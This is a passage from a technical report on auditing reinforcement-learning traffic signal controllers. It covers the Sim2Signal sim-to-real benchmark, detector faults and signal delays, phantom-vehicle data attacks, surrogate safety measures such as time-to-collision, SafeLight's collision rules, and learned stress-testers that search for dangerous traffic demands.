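An auditor may have only a record of what the controller observed and did, without the network or a good surrogate. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) built a tool for this case in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*. They trained DQN controllers for one simulated junction with four possible phases, using yes-or-no inputs for whether a vehicle was in each stretch of each approach. They then ran each trained controller 100 times and recorded the inputs and the chosen phase.

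Each record becomes a logical statement, such as "vehicle here, none there, east–west green". Knowledge compilation rewrites these statements as a diagram that makes it fast to count the records matching given facts. Counts multiply where the diagram joins facts with "and", because the parts share no variables, and add where it joins them with "or", because the branches exclude each other. The likelihood of a phase given partial facts is the number of records that match both the facts and the phase, divided by the number that match the facts.

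One controller's inputs covered the nearest seven stretches of each approach. It gave east–west straight traffic the green in 37.3 per cent of cases overall, and in 58.2 per cent of cases with a vehicle in the stretch nearest the stop line on the eastern approach. North–south straight traffic still got the green in 21.4 per cent of the latter cases. The tool can also start from a chosen phase and show which approaches are likely to be occupied.

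These percentages are based on distinct situations, so one that occurred a thousand times counts the same as one that occurred once. In another query, the nearest vehicle was on the eastern straight-ahead lanes, the left-turn lane was unknown and everything else was empty. The answer was 50 per cent for each of the two east–west phases. A controller that chooses one phase when the left-turn lane is occupied and the other when it is empty would produce this result, so the even split need not mean the controller was undecided.

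The tool also has no information about situations missing from the log. Seven stretches on each of eight approaches give 56 yes-or-no inputs, or about 7 × 10^16 possible combinations. A log of 100 runs of 90 minutes, with a decision every ten seconds or more, contains at most 54,000 decisions. Most combinations will never occur on a real street, but the log will miss some unusual ones that do. For an outsider, the method's advantage is that it needs nothing from the builder except the log. It would work equally well on a conventional signal or a police officer directing traffic.

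### From one junction's rules to the whole street

If all thirteen signals on the Bristol street ran LI × DI², the formula would determine which phase each signal chose for any set of queues. But the queues would still depend on the platoons arriving from the previous junction and on the distance between junctions, as they did with the neural controllers, so an auditor could not predict them from the formula alone.

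Readable rules still make it easier to audit a whole network. Anyone can copy a published formula into an independent simulator and test an entire district without the builder's software. A simple enough rule may also allow a proof about the whole network, like the stability proof for max-pressure. But Liao and colleagues support LI × DI² only with simulations, and each term a search adds to a rule makes such a proof harder to find.

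Poupart and colleagues argue for keeping the trained network and explaining it directly. They say extraction takes a lot of computing and scales poorly to large systems, while models designed to be readable are often too rigid to perform well or to capture behaviour that emerges among many agents. Direct methods also work on existing networks and can follow them during training.

The evidence from traffic signals supports the point about scale, since HydraViper's seven junctions were, as far as its designers knew, the largest team controlled by readable multi-agent methods. It supports the point about performance much less, because short formulas have matched or beaten neural controllers on most of the standard road networks. The argument about emergent behaviour counts against both approaches, because you could not see a green wave in either the weights or the formula of a single controller.

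Their argument is strongest for a city that already runs a neural controller. A surrogate that agrees with the controller two times out of three cannot show why a particular side street waited, so the auditor has to test the network itself. A city that is still choosing a controller can avoid this problem by requiring that readable rules control the lights directly.

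## What goes wrong outside the training simulator: the Sim2Signal benchmark

Readable rules and neural networks share a weakness, because people tune both in a simulator. The formula LI × DI² suits simulated traffic, where drivers pull away briskly, detectors never fail and lights change on request. Any of these may be different on a real street, which causes the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have proposed many remedies, but they usually test each one on their own road network, against the one problem it was built for. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 remedies under the same test rules to find out which problems do the most damage and whether a remedy that works in one town also works in another.

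### Two simulators and four gaps

Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in CityFlow and then ran them in SUMO, which played the part of the street. They used ten road networks with between 1 and 16 signals, a single junction and a larger network from each of five places: Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. The controllers were a DQN and PressLight. Before changing anything else, the researchers adjusted the simulated vehicles until each trained controller had nearly the same average travel time in both simulators. The remaining differences were between 0.3 and 19 seconds. They then changed one thing in SUMO and measured

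Δ = average travel time in SUMO − average travel time in CityFlow.

At the single Bullhead City junction, the DQN averaged 118 seconds in CityFlow and 127 in SUMO, so Δ was 9 before any change. With detectors that covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line, its average in SUMO rose to 2,333 seconds and Δ to about 2,215. Only 81 vehicles got through in the simulated hour, instead of about 1,370. The junction had seized up, and the exact size of the average in such a case depends on how long the simulation runs. PressLight averaged 131 seconds at the same junction with the same detectors.

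The changes fall into four groups, one for each part of the learning problem:

- The observation gap is a difference in what the controller receives. For example, a broken detector reports an empty lane for the whole hour while cars queue on it.
- The action gap is a difference in what happens to its choices. A signal with a countdown display changes only when the countdown ends, so a phase requested now may start 20 seconds later. Ring-and-barrier rules can also forbid the change altogether.
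- The transition gap is a difference in how traffic moves. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so they need 20 seconds instead of about 4 to reach 10 metres per second, and each green serves fewer of them.
- The reward gap is a difference in what counts as good control. The controller trains to shorten queues, but the city also cares about near-crashes, emissions or fairness.

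The benchmark has 33 settings: 16 for observation, 9 for action and 4 each for transition and reward. Direct transfer, which runs the trained controller without any remedy, lost performance in all four groups. Delayed switching had the highest median loss and forbidden phase changes one of the lowest. Among the detector problems, short detection zones hurt performance most and broken detectors least.

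### Late lights

The table gives the DQN's average travel time in seconds when every change of phase takes effect 20 seconds late. Oblivious-Q trains with the delay but still chooses phases based on the queues it currently observes. Delayed-Q predicts the queues that will exist when its choice takes effect. Max-pressure appears for comparison.

| Road network | CityFlow, no delay | Direct transfer | Oblivious-Q | Delayed-Q | Max-pressure |
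|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 16 signals | 76 | 554 | 390 | 96 | 582 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 118 | 2,171 | 238 | 139 | 280 |
| Cologne, 3 signals | 67 | 346 | 348 | 85 | 435 |
| Hangzhou, 1 signal | 114 | 356 | 334 | 327 | 505 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 355 | 1,070 | 873 | 622 | 908 |

Predicting future queues helps a controller whose requests take effect late. Suppose it decides every 10 seconds, and two earlier requests for north–south green have yet to take effect. Twelve cars wait north–south and eight east–west. If the controller uses the present counts, it requests north–south green again. But the two pending greens will release about ten cars, so by the time the new request takes effect, perhaps four cars will be waiting north–south and twelve east–west. Delayed-Q runs the present queues through a learned traffic model, one pending request at a time, and chooses for the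 queues it predicts. Oblivious-Q trains with the delay, but that is not enough because it ignores the pending requests, and the same queues lead to different results depending on which requests are pending.

Delayed-Q always assumed a delay of 20 seconds. Even this poor estimate helped when the true delay was 60 seconds: its average in Tempe was 140 seconds, compared with 526 for direct transfer. Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the remedies for the action gap work across all the networks they tried, but Hangzhou is a partial exception. At the single junction there, Delayed-Q helped little, and with a 30-second delay the other predictive method, PRLight, raised PressLight's average from 481 seconds to 567.

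Forbidden phase changes call for a simpler remedy. In the benchmark, when a controller requests a phase that the rules do not allow next, the signal ignores the request and keeps its current phase. A controller that repeats the request can hold one green for a long time. At the Tempe junction, one version of the barrier rules raised the DQN's average travel time to 1,007 seconds, compared with 159 seconds when the rules limited only the length of each green. Combining action masking with training on randomly generated rules brought the average back to about 161 seconds. Delay was the most severe problem and forbidden changes were one of the mildest, but the remedies repaired both.

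### Short-sighted and broken detectors

Remedies for detector problems were much less dependable. The best known, domain randomisation, varies the detectors at random during training in the hope that the controller will cope with whatever it meets later. The table shows average travel times in seconds for the DQN when detectors covered only 20 metres of road, and for a fixed-time plan that gives every phase 30 seconds and uses no detectors.

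| Road network | Direct transfer | Domain randomisation | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 665 | 158 | 198 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 670 | 327 | 133 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 386 | 226 | 194 |
| Cologne, 3 signals | 494 | 145 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 38 | 132 | 54 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 305 | 735 | 107 |

The same remedy for the same fault cut travel time by about three-quarters at the Tempe junction and more than doubled it in both Ingolstadt networks. Results from a mild fault also did not predict those from a severe one. On the Bullhead City network with three signals, travel time under direct transfer averaged 386 seconds when detectors covered 20 metres and 2,076 seconds when they covered 50.

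The remedies did worst when detectors failed. In this part of the benchmark, each lane's detector fails with a set probability, from 5 to 70 per cent, and reports zero vehicles for the whole run. The lower rates are realistic. A seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors, which Al Rafi and colleagues cite, found that a quarter reported nothing. On the Hangzhou network of 16 signals, with a 20 per cent failure rate, direct transfer averaged 450 seconds and the six remedies averaged between 527 and 1,041. At the Tempe junction, with a 50 per cent rate, direct transfer averaged 155 seconds and the remedies between 233 and 485. But in Bullhead City, with three signals and a 20 per cent rate, a remedy called reconstruction, which estimates the true counts from the faulty ones, cut the average from 458 seconds to 164.

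The remedies may have worked poorly because a zero from a broken detector looks exactly like a zero from an empty lane. Random noise is easier to handle because errors in different lanes partly cancel out. Conventional actuated signals avoid confusing broken detectors with empty lanes because their broken detectors normally report that a vehicle is always present, a convention that none of the remedies in the benchmark copied.

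The evidence that remedies do harm here is also weaker than it appears, because each direct-transfer figure comes from one run with one random set of broken detectors. At four of the five single junctions, the unmitigated DQN's figures, including the number of vehicles served, were identical at failure rates of 5 and 20 per cent, probably because the same lanes failed in both runs. The remedies' figures are averages over five evaluations, in which different lanes may have failed. On the Cologne corridor, direct transfer averaged 144 seconds at a 5 per cent rate and 82 seconds at 20 per cent, so which detectors failed mattered more than how many. Repeating every test with many random sets of failures would show how often the remedies do harm.

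### A hidden objective

Travel time cannot measure the reward gap, because the objective itself changes. Al Rafi and colleagues instead trained a reference controller (the oracle) directly on the new objective in SUMO and calculated each controller's regret, which is the oracle's score minus the controller's own. In the safety setting, the objective penalises queues with a weight of 0.5 and conflicts with a weight of 2, after scaling both to comparable sizes. A conflict occurs when a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if both kept their current speeds. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second, 9 metres behind one travelling at 4 metres per second, would hit it in 9/8, or about 1.1, seconds. CityFlow cannot compute conflicts, so a controller trained there can reduce them only indirectly.

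The researchers built three remedies, since none existed for signals, and these could use only a total score for each hour of simulated street operation. Reward inference uses these totals to estimate the hidden weights. Suppose the objective is −(*a* × queue + *b* × waiting). One trial controller has a queue value of 4, a waiting value of 6 and a score of −8, and another has a queue value of 6, a waiting value of 2 and a score of −5. Then 4*a* + 6*b* = 8 and 6*a* + 2*b* = 5, which gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, and the builder can retrain with these weights in CityFlow. In practice there are more components and the scores are noisy, so the method fits the weights statistically.

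Reward inference was the only remedy that improved on direct transfer. The other two tried many sets of weights and kept the one that scored best, but they did worse than direct transfer. The comparison favours reward inference, however, because only it could fall back on the original controller if retraining did not help, so it could never do worse than direct transfer. Allowing all three to fall back would show how much the estimated weights contributed.

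The researchers' first fairness objective also had a flaw that any city writing a fairness target could repeat. It penalized queues and differences in the number of vehicles served from each approach. A gridlocked junction serves almost no vehicles from any approach, so the difference is close to zero, and gridlock scored better than letting traffic through. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

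### Why estimating the change tends to work better

The most successful remedies usually estimated what had changed, whether it was the queues at the end of a delay, the true count behind a faulty reading or the weights in a new objective. Domain randomisation and several related methods try to make the controller respond the same way despite the change, which discards information. Suppose a detector reports three cars. If it covers 100 metres, three cars are waiting, but if it covers only the length of three cars, there may be three or thirty. A controller trained to respond the same way whatever the detector's length has to compromise between the two cases. A method that estimates the length can treat the second reading as a lower limit.

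This is only a tendency. Under changed driving conditions, estimating the drivers' behaviour recovered about as much as training across a wide range of behaviour. For forbidden phase changes, random training rules combined with masking did best, perhaps because masking already gives the controller the available phases and so makes estimation less important. A wrong estimate can also do harm, as happened with PRLight in Hangzhou.

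### What the second simulator leaves out

The benchmark uses SUMO in place of real streets, so it measures how well controllers move between two simulators. It has no pedestrians, it changes one part of the problem at a time, and each controller comes from a single training run. Both simulators use the same road layouts, demand and signal settings, although a builder's estimates of demand are likely to be wrong on a real street. The reported figures for the remedies are averages of the five best of up to 100 evaluations in SUMO. Al Rafi and colleagues call this rule deliberately generous, and a city could apply it only by first running weaker versions of the controllers on its own drivers.

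The adjustment that made the simulators agree also has a limited scope, because the researchers made it for the learned controllers. At the single Hangzhou junction, the DQN's average travel time differed by 0.3 seconds between the two simulators, but the fixed-time plan averaged 277 seconds in SUMO and about 552 in CityFlow. Showing that a simulator reproduces traffic under today's signals therefore does not show that it will predict traffic under different ones.

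### Demand the controller has not met

Kwesiga and colleagues kept the simulator the same and changed the traffic. At their eight-phase junction, they defined demand patterns by how many vehicles travel from each road to each other road, and measured the difference between two patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They trained one controller on pattern A only and another on A, B and C. On pattern A, both controllers reduced delay on all eight movements by 11 to 32 per cent compared with actuated control. Delay fell least for straight-ahead traffic on the busy main road.

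The hardest test was pattern D, which differed from A by 0.60. The controller trained only on A did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight and turning left. The controller trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements, but vehicles turning left from the side street, 60 an hour in each direction, waited slightly longer. The reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so a controller can improve it by neglecting a movement with few vehicles. Pattern D was also closer to the second controller's training, since it differed by only 0.35 from B, one of the three training patterns. The second controller's success is therefore better evidence that varied training helps than that the controller can handle unfamiliar traffic.

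The comparison with actuated control was stricter than usual because the researchers optimised the actuated settings separately for every test pattern, while the learned controllers stayed fixed. But the learned controllers used lane-by-lane counts, which need video or data from the vehicles themselves. The tests also covered only demand from half the junction's capacity to slightly above it. Outside that range, minimum or maximum greens determine most of the timing, so the choice of controller makes little difference. The savings of 11 to 32 per cent are therefore not an estimate for a whole day.

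### Blocked lanes

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested what happens when a crash or breakdown blocks part of a road. They placed two blockages at random in each simulated hour and modelled how drivers respond. Some drivers hear about the blockage and change route, while those approaching it brake and change lanes. A driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour begins to slow 63 metres away (35 metres for reacting and 29 for braking, each rounded). The learned controllers were trained both with and without such blockages. The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without blockages and then with them.

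| Road network | Fixed-time | Greedy rule | Independent DQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 signals | 205 / 214 | 145 / 161 | 146 / 192 | 160 / 187 | 216 / 234 |
| Cologne corridor, 3 signals | 76 / 117 | 135 / 158 | 92 / 150 | 111 / 179 | 88 / 127 |
| Cologne district, 8 signals | 115 / 129 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 102 | 99 / 107 | 98 / 109 |
| Ingolstadt district, 21 signals | 295 / 309 | 302 / 334 | 243 / 263 | 285 / 307 | 253 / 282 |

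When lanes were blocked, a simple rule beat every learned controller on three of these four networks. A learned controller did better only on the largest network, the Ingolstadt district. The learned controllers' results are also overstated, since they come from each method's best stretch of consecutive training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues consider FMA2C the most robust of the learned methods. Its travel times rose by the smallest percentage on the grid and the Cologne corridor, but MPLight's rose by less in both districts. On the grid, blockages lengthened FMA2C's trips by 9 per cent and the independent DQN's by 32 per cent. But the DQN was still much faster with blockages (192 seconds against 234), and FMA2C was slower than the fixed-time plan with or without them. A controller that is already slow on a normal day can show a smaller percentage increase on a bad one, so an auditor should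 ask for travel times as well as percentages.

Training with blockages did not help the controllers handle them in later tests. The researchers suggest that controllers also need input indicating that an incident has happened. The group's later planning controller receives the location of each blockage. This is consistent with the pattern in Sim2Signal, where information about what had changed helped more than training on similar changes.

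### How the baseline changes the verdict

The quality of the fixed-time plan can decide whether a learned controller seems to beat it. Sim2Signal and the study of blocked lanes both simulate the three-signal Cologne corridor in SUMO. In Sim2Signal, travel time averaged 169 seconds under the fixed-time plan and 71 under the DQN before any change to the conditions, so learning seems to cut it by more than half. In the study of blocked lanes, which took its fixed plans from real signal timings or existing benchmarks, the fixed plan averaged 76 seconds and the DQN 92. The vehicle settings and the DQNs also differed, but most of the reversal comes from the plan. On the Ingolstadt corridor, the two studies' fixed-time plans gave similar travel times, 107 and 117 seconds, so the problem is not universal.

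Learning can also lose its advantage when it is compared with a stronger rule-based controller. At the Hangzhou junction with detectors that covered 100 metres, the DQN averaged 118 seconds, the fixed-time plan 277 and max-pressure 107. Of the three studies, only Kwesiga and colleagues compared learning with an actuated signal, which Sim2Signal and the study of blocked lanes did not include.

Yet the same crude fixed-time plan becomes hard to beat when conditions worsen, because it doesn't depend on detectors. On the Tempe network of 16 signals, it averaged 133 seconds, while the DQN averaged 82 with a full view of the traffic. With detectors that covered 100 metres or less, no combination of learned controller and remedy did better than 158. Such short ranges are ordinary. Detector handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues cite give about 60 metres for video and at most about 35 for most wire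 loops. At the Ingolstadt junction, the DQN normally averaged 36 seconds and the fixed plan 54, but in the snow setting the plan averaged 113 and the best learned controller 141. A weak baseline thus exaggerates the benefit of learning in good conditions, and leaving it out of tests in bad conditions hides that it can outperform the learned controllers.

An auditor therefore has to test the controller on the streets it will serve, with the faults those streets have, and against the signal it would replace. Much of this is possible without the builder's help. Al Rafi and colleagues released their code and trained controllers, and SUMO gives the same result every time for the same controller and settings, so an outsider can check their deployment figures exactly. Retraining gives only similar figures, because CityFlow varies slightly from run to run. The auditor can also measure the switching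 delay by comparing the controller's log with a video of the lights, and find the length of road each detector covers from a site plan. With these values, the auditor can rerun the tests many times with different random failures and see how often the learned controller does worse than the existing signal.

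## False data and deliberate stress tests: Hennepin County and a learned tester

The broken detectors and late lights in Sim2Signal were accidental. People can also feed a signal false data deliberately, to disrupt a street or to find out how a controller fails. *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) simulates such interference at four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota. CAVs are connected and automated vehicles, which could one day report their arrival to the signals ahead.

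### Phantom vehicles in Hennepin County

The University of Minnesota researchers modelled the four junctions in SUMO, using the county's traffic volumes for a peak and an off-peak period. A separate DQN ran each junction. Each DQN's inputs were the numbers of arriving and departing vehicles in each group of lanes, and its reward was the reduction in total waiting time since its previous decision. The researchers compared the DQNs with a fixed-time plan based on Webster's method, a standard formula for calculating signal timings from average flows.

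They then added phantom vehicles to the counts at all four junctions. Each false count added vehicles to one randomly chosen phase, about one on average at the mildest of five levels and about five at the most severe. The researchers simulated 45 minutes of traffic ten times at each level and tracked the number of stopped vehicles.

In off-peak traffic with true counts, the DQN kept fewer vehicles stopped than the fixed-time plan. Its performance worsened as the false counts grew. At the peak, demand was too high for any controller to keep queues stable. The DQN still generally did better than the fixed-time plan with true counts, but its performance deteriorated badly with false ones. Stern and Kiani publish these results as curves without totals, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with other studies.

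The fixed-time plan performed the same throughout because it uses no counts. In *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, Stern calls such controllers "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". This is true only of false counts, because a fixed-time plan still runs on software that an intruder might reach. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, found 17 software faults in three conventional controllers, two of which had been tested with live signals. Anyone with access to the controller's network could exploit four of the faults. The effects of the 17 faults included stopped controllers and shortened clearance times.

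The DQN was also lightly trained. It had ten training runs of ten minutes each, if the simulator's time unit is a second, whereas the Bristol controllers had 500 runs of nearly three hours each. The DQN's last layer converted its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so they could not represent the Q-values that a DQN normally learns. False counts might harm a better controller less, or they might harm it more because it would start from better performance.

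### Why live data brings both the gain and the weakness

Suppose five vehicles usually wait on a side street at a certain time of day, and a controller estimates the queue as

*w* × (live count) + (1 − *w*) × 5.

With *w* = 0 the controller ignores its detectors, like a fixed-time plan, and with *w* = 1 it relies on them completely. If 12 vehicles are waiting one evening after a football match, the controller estimates 5 with *w* = 0, 8.5 with *w* = 0.5 and 12 with *w* = 1. Seven phantom vehicles on an ordinary evening produce the same three estimates. No value of *w* lets the controller respond to the football crowd and ignore the phantoms, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart.

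False counts change a decision most easily when the true counts are small. Four phantom vehicles on the side street make it look busier than the main road if the true counts are three on the side street and six on the main road, but not if they are 15 and 30. Small errors should therefore cause more wrong decisions in light traffic, but each wrong decision causes more delay at the peak, when there is no spare green time to make up the loss.

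Actuated signals also depend on live data, but their maximum greens limit how much time a false call can waste. Stern and Kiani note that learned controllers have no such guarantee, but they did not run an actuated signal on the same false counts, so their experiment doesn't show whether false data would hurt a learned controller more than the actuated signals that many American cities already use. A maximum green set outside the neural network would limit how long each mistake lasts, but the controller could repeat the mistake in the next cycle.

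### Comparing counts between junctions

As a remedy, Stern proposes what he calls federation, in which junctions share their counts, look for inconsistencies and average the results. The abstract of his report with Kiani states that federation can overcome the vulnerability, but their simulation tested ways of sharing rewards, which does not involve comparing counts. Giving each controller a reward that combined its own result with those of its immediate neighbours left fewer vehicles stopped than giving all four junctions a shared reward. The noise level in that test was also 0.11, compared with 1 to 5 in the attacks. According to the university's article, the simulation did not include cross-checking.

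Cross-checking is sound in principle, because vehicles that arrive at one junction must have come from somewhere. Suppose that in five minutes 40 vehicles leave a western junction towards an eastern one, which then reports 52 arrivals. If no other road or driveway joins the street between them, 12 vehicles have no origin and at least one count is wrong. But if a supermarket car park between the junctions can add eight vehicles and the detectors can miscount by four, a difference of 12 is normal. The check would expose only large falsehoods. Comparing totals over an hour would reveal smaller persistent errors, because random miscounts partly cancel out, but by then the false data would have affected the lights for an hour.

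Averaging is a weaker defence than rejecting the suspect figure. The average of 40 and 52 is 46, so half the error remains, and a junction that had the correct count ends up using a wrong one. Agreement between junctions also means little if the same vehicles supply both counts, so a different kind of sensor, such as a wire loop in the road, would be a better check than a second junction. Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020), in *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, analysed attacks in which a network of connected vehicles acts against multi-agent signals.

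When a check fails, the controller needs a safe fallback. This could be a fixed-time plan, which would limit the harm to that plan's ordinary inefficiency. But a real surge from an unusual direction can look like inconsistent data, and the controller would then stop using live data on the evenings when it helps most.

### Danger that delay does not measure

Stern and Kiani warn that false data could cause accidents by irritating drivers, but they measured only stopped vehicles. Crashes are so rare that collecting enough to study at a single junction may take years, so researchers count close encounters instead. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews these surrogate safety measures and concludes that none suits every situation.

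The most common measure is time-to-collision, which Sim2Signal's safety objective used with a threshold of 1.5 seconds. In its simple form, it works for one car following another but can mislead where paths cross. Post-encroachment time covers that case. If a turning car leaves the spot where the paths meet at 10.0 seconds and an oncoming car reaches it at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Because this value is known only after the second car arrives, it can inform an audit or the next signal cycle but can't trigger a warning in time.

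Neither measure includes severity, though 1.2 seconds between a lorry and a pedestrian matters more than between two slow cars. Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crashes from near misses. Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year under three seconds, 100 under two and 10 under one. Encounters become ten times rarer with each second less, so extending the pattern to zero gives one crash a year. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues close to zero, where there are hardly any data.

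A signal can raise the risk of a crash without showing conflicting greens. In the example at the start of the report, a yellow of 3.2 seconds and a clearance of 2.0 seconds suited a driver at 30 miles per hour. A driver at 45 miles per hour (66 feet per second), with the same reaction time and braking, needs 66 + 66²/20 = 284 feet to stop. That driver covers 343 feet in 5.2 seconds, but needs 90 of those feet to get a 20-foot car through the 70-foot junction. A car more than 253 feet away when the yellow starts therefore has not cleared the junction when the other road gets its green. Drivers between 253 and 284 feet away are in what engineers call the dilemma zone, where they can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time.

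Every yellow puts any driver in that strip at risk, so a controller that switches more often creates more chances of a crash. A signal that switched every 17 seconds, the shortest interval possible for the Bristol controllers, would show 212 yellows an hour, and one that switched every 40 seconds would show 90. If one yellow in twenty caught a driver in the zone, the faster signal would catch about eleven drivers an hour and the slower one four or five. The conflict monitor would detect nothing unusual in either case.

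A controller can also pick a better moment to switch. Bodagala and Bodagala (2026), in *UCATSC*, built a rule-based controller that estimates the dilemma-zone risk before each yellow and blocks the change if the risk is too high. In their main simulations it put no driver in the zone, whereas a DQN, max-pressure and a longest-queue rule all did. They caution that this result depends on their driver model and does not guarantee anything about crashes on real streets.

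But responsive signals are not necessarily more dangerous. *Effect of signal timing on vehicles’ near misses at intersections* cites a study of more than 170 junctions in Florida, in which those with adaptive signals had fewer crashes than those with isolated ones. That study used timing sheets and had no data on the traffic itself.

### SafeLight: collision rules in training

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tried to prevent collisions by building traffic engineers' rules for left turns into a learned controller. During a protected left turn, conflicting traffic is stopped, while drivers making a permitted left turn have a green light but must wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. Permitted turns save time but cause more crashes, and the conflict monitor allows them because they are lawful. US guidelines describe when they are unsafe, for example when the 85th-percentile speed of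 oncoming traffic is above 45 miles per hour.

The researchers put such rules into different parts of the learning process. In one version, software checks each action and turns the left-turn light red if the rules forbid the turn. Two others penalise the controller for preferring unsafe actions, one through its reward and the other through the error that training minimises. Giving the network the result of the rule check as an extra input brought no clear benefit. The table shows results at an artificial junction, averaged over ten runs.

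| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight, penalty in training error | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight, checked actions | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, penalty in reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Earlier method, weighted reward | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |

The learned controller without safety rules had the least delay, so an auditor who looked only at delay would have ranked it first, but it had 3.5 times as many collisions as the fixed-time plan. All three versions of SafeLight had less delay and fewer collisions than the fixed-time plan, so at this junction a learned controller could be made safer without losing all the gain from learning. The comparison is imperfect because the SafeLight versions in the table learned with PPO, while the unprotected controller learned with a variant of DQN.

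SUMO's drivers normally avoid one another, so Du and colleagues induced collisions by raising the probability that a driver ignores vehicles already in the junction. The figures can rank controllers under equally reckless driving, but they do not predict real crashes. The best two versions averaged 0.2 and 0.0 collisions per run, or two collisions and none in ten runs. That difference is too small to rank them, because a controller that averages 0.2 would have no collisions in ten runs about one time in seven.

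Du and colleagues expected that checking actions would prevent every collision. They replayed the remaining collisions and found that they happened around the yellow light. In one, a left-turning car entered on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. The left-turn rules did not cover that case, so the check allowed it.

Later work has tried to replace SafeLight's yes-or-no rules with an estimated crash cost. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model*, trained a model on simulated traffic at a Melbourne junction to predict the cost in money of the crashes that a signal plan risks, based on their probability and severity. A controller can then weigh that cost against drivers' time. For example, if a protected turn avoids $2.00 of expected crash cost but delays other drivers by 400 seconds in total, the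 delay costs $2.22 at $20 an hour, so the controller would not protect the turn. Their case study found that longer protected turns may reduce risk and that too much protection causes congestion. A city can read and change the prices used in this calculation, but it cannot do the same with a preference encoded in a network's weights.

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, built different rules into training. They limited how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a phase or a light. Training maximises

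return − λ × (cost − limit),

where the cost measures how often the controller breaks the rules, and λ rises as long as the estimated cost is above the limit. Their method did 10 to 13 per cent better than three other multi-agent methods on three sets of real traffic data. But the limit applies to an average, and the cost records only whether a light has broken its rule. A side street that the controller skips fifty times too often costs no more at that moment than one it skips once too often. A maximum wait in the cabinet software would be cruder and would hold every time.

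### A tester that learns

SafeLight protects against dangers that engineers have already described. *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to look for dangers that nobody has listed, by searching for traffic demands that make a given controller unsafe in a virtual junction.

In this kind of search, the signal controller no longer learns and becomes part of the environment. A tester program learns instead, choosing the traffic and earning a higher reward the more dangerous the outcome. If it tries heavy left turns from the south and near misses rise slightly, then adds fast oncoming traffic and they rise sharply, it will go on to try variations on that combination. A random search would be as likely to return to light traffic. The tester needs only to run the controller and observe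 the results, so the method works on any design, and an auditor could use it without access to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues measure a controller's expected safety risk by combining the severity of simulated near-crashes with the likelihood of the demand that produced them. They estimate the likelihood from more than 11 years of recorded traffic volumes. In a simplified version, a controller might meet three kinds of traffic:

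| Traffic | Probability | Severity before re-training | Severity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 1 | 1 |
| Busy evening | 0.099 | 3 | 3 |
| Festival | 0.001 | 50 | 10 |

The expected risk before re-training is 0.900 + 0.297 + 0.050 = 1.247. Re-training cuts the danger on festival days by four-fifths, but expected risk falls only to 1.207 because those days contributed just 0.050 to the total. Weighting by likelihood keeps the tester from penalizing a controller for traffic that never occurs, but it can make a severe failure look negligible. An auditor would want the worst case listed separately.

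The likelihood of rare traffic patterns is hard to estimate even from a long record. If a pattern never appeared in eleven years, or about 4,000 days, it could still occur as often as once in 1,300 days, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A new shopping centre could also make it common.

After the search, Zhang and colleagues re-train the unsafe controllers with more of the demands that caused trouble, without changing the network's architecture. They report that this consistently reduced expected risk with a slight to modest loss of efficiency, and that it reduced risk significantly more than re-training that ignored the dangerous demands.

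Other researchers have used the same approach against congestion. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, simulated nine junctions in central Athens with one recorded and seven artificial traffic scenarios. They estimated the mixture of the eight that was worst for the controllers and continued training on it. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) reports that training on the worst demands improved results under almost all demands on an artificial grid and in Monaco. This fits Kwesiga and colleagues' finding that a controller trained on one traffic pattern can do badly on a very different one. These results concern delay, though, and a controller that moves unusual traffic efficiently may still do so dangerously.

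A learned tester can also search for the false data that does the most harm. Li, Zhu and Feng did this in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* for adaptive signals that rely on data from connected vehicles, without using knowledge of how the signals work internally. The false data in Hennepin County was random, so it probably understates the harm that equally small but deliberately chosen errors could do.

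### What a clean result is worth

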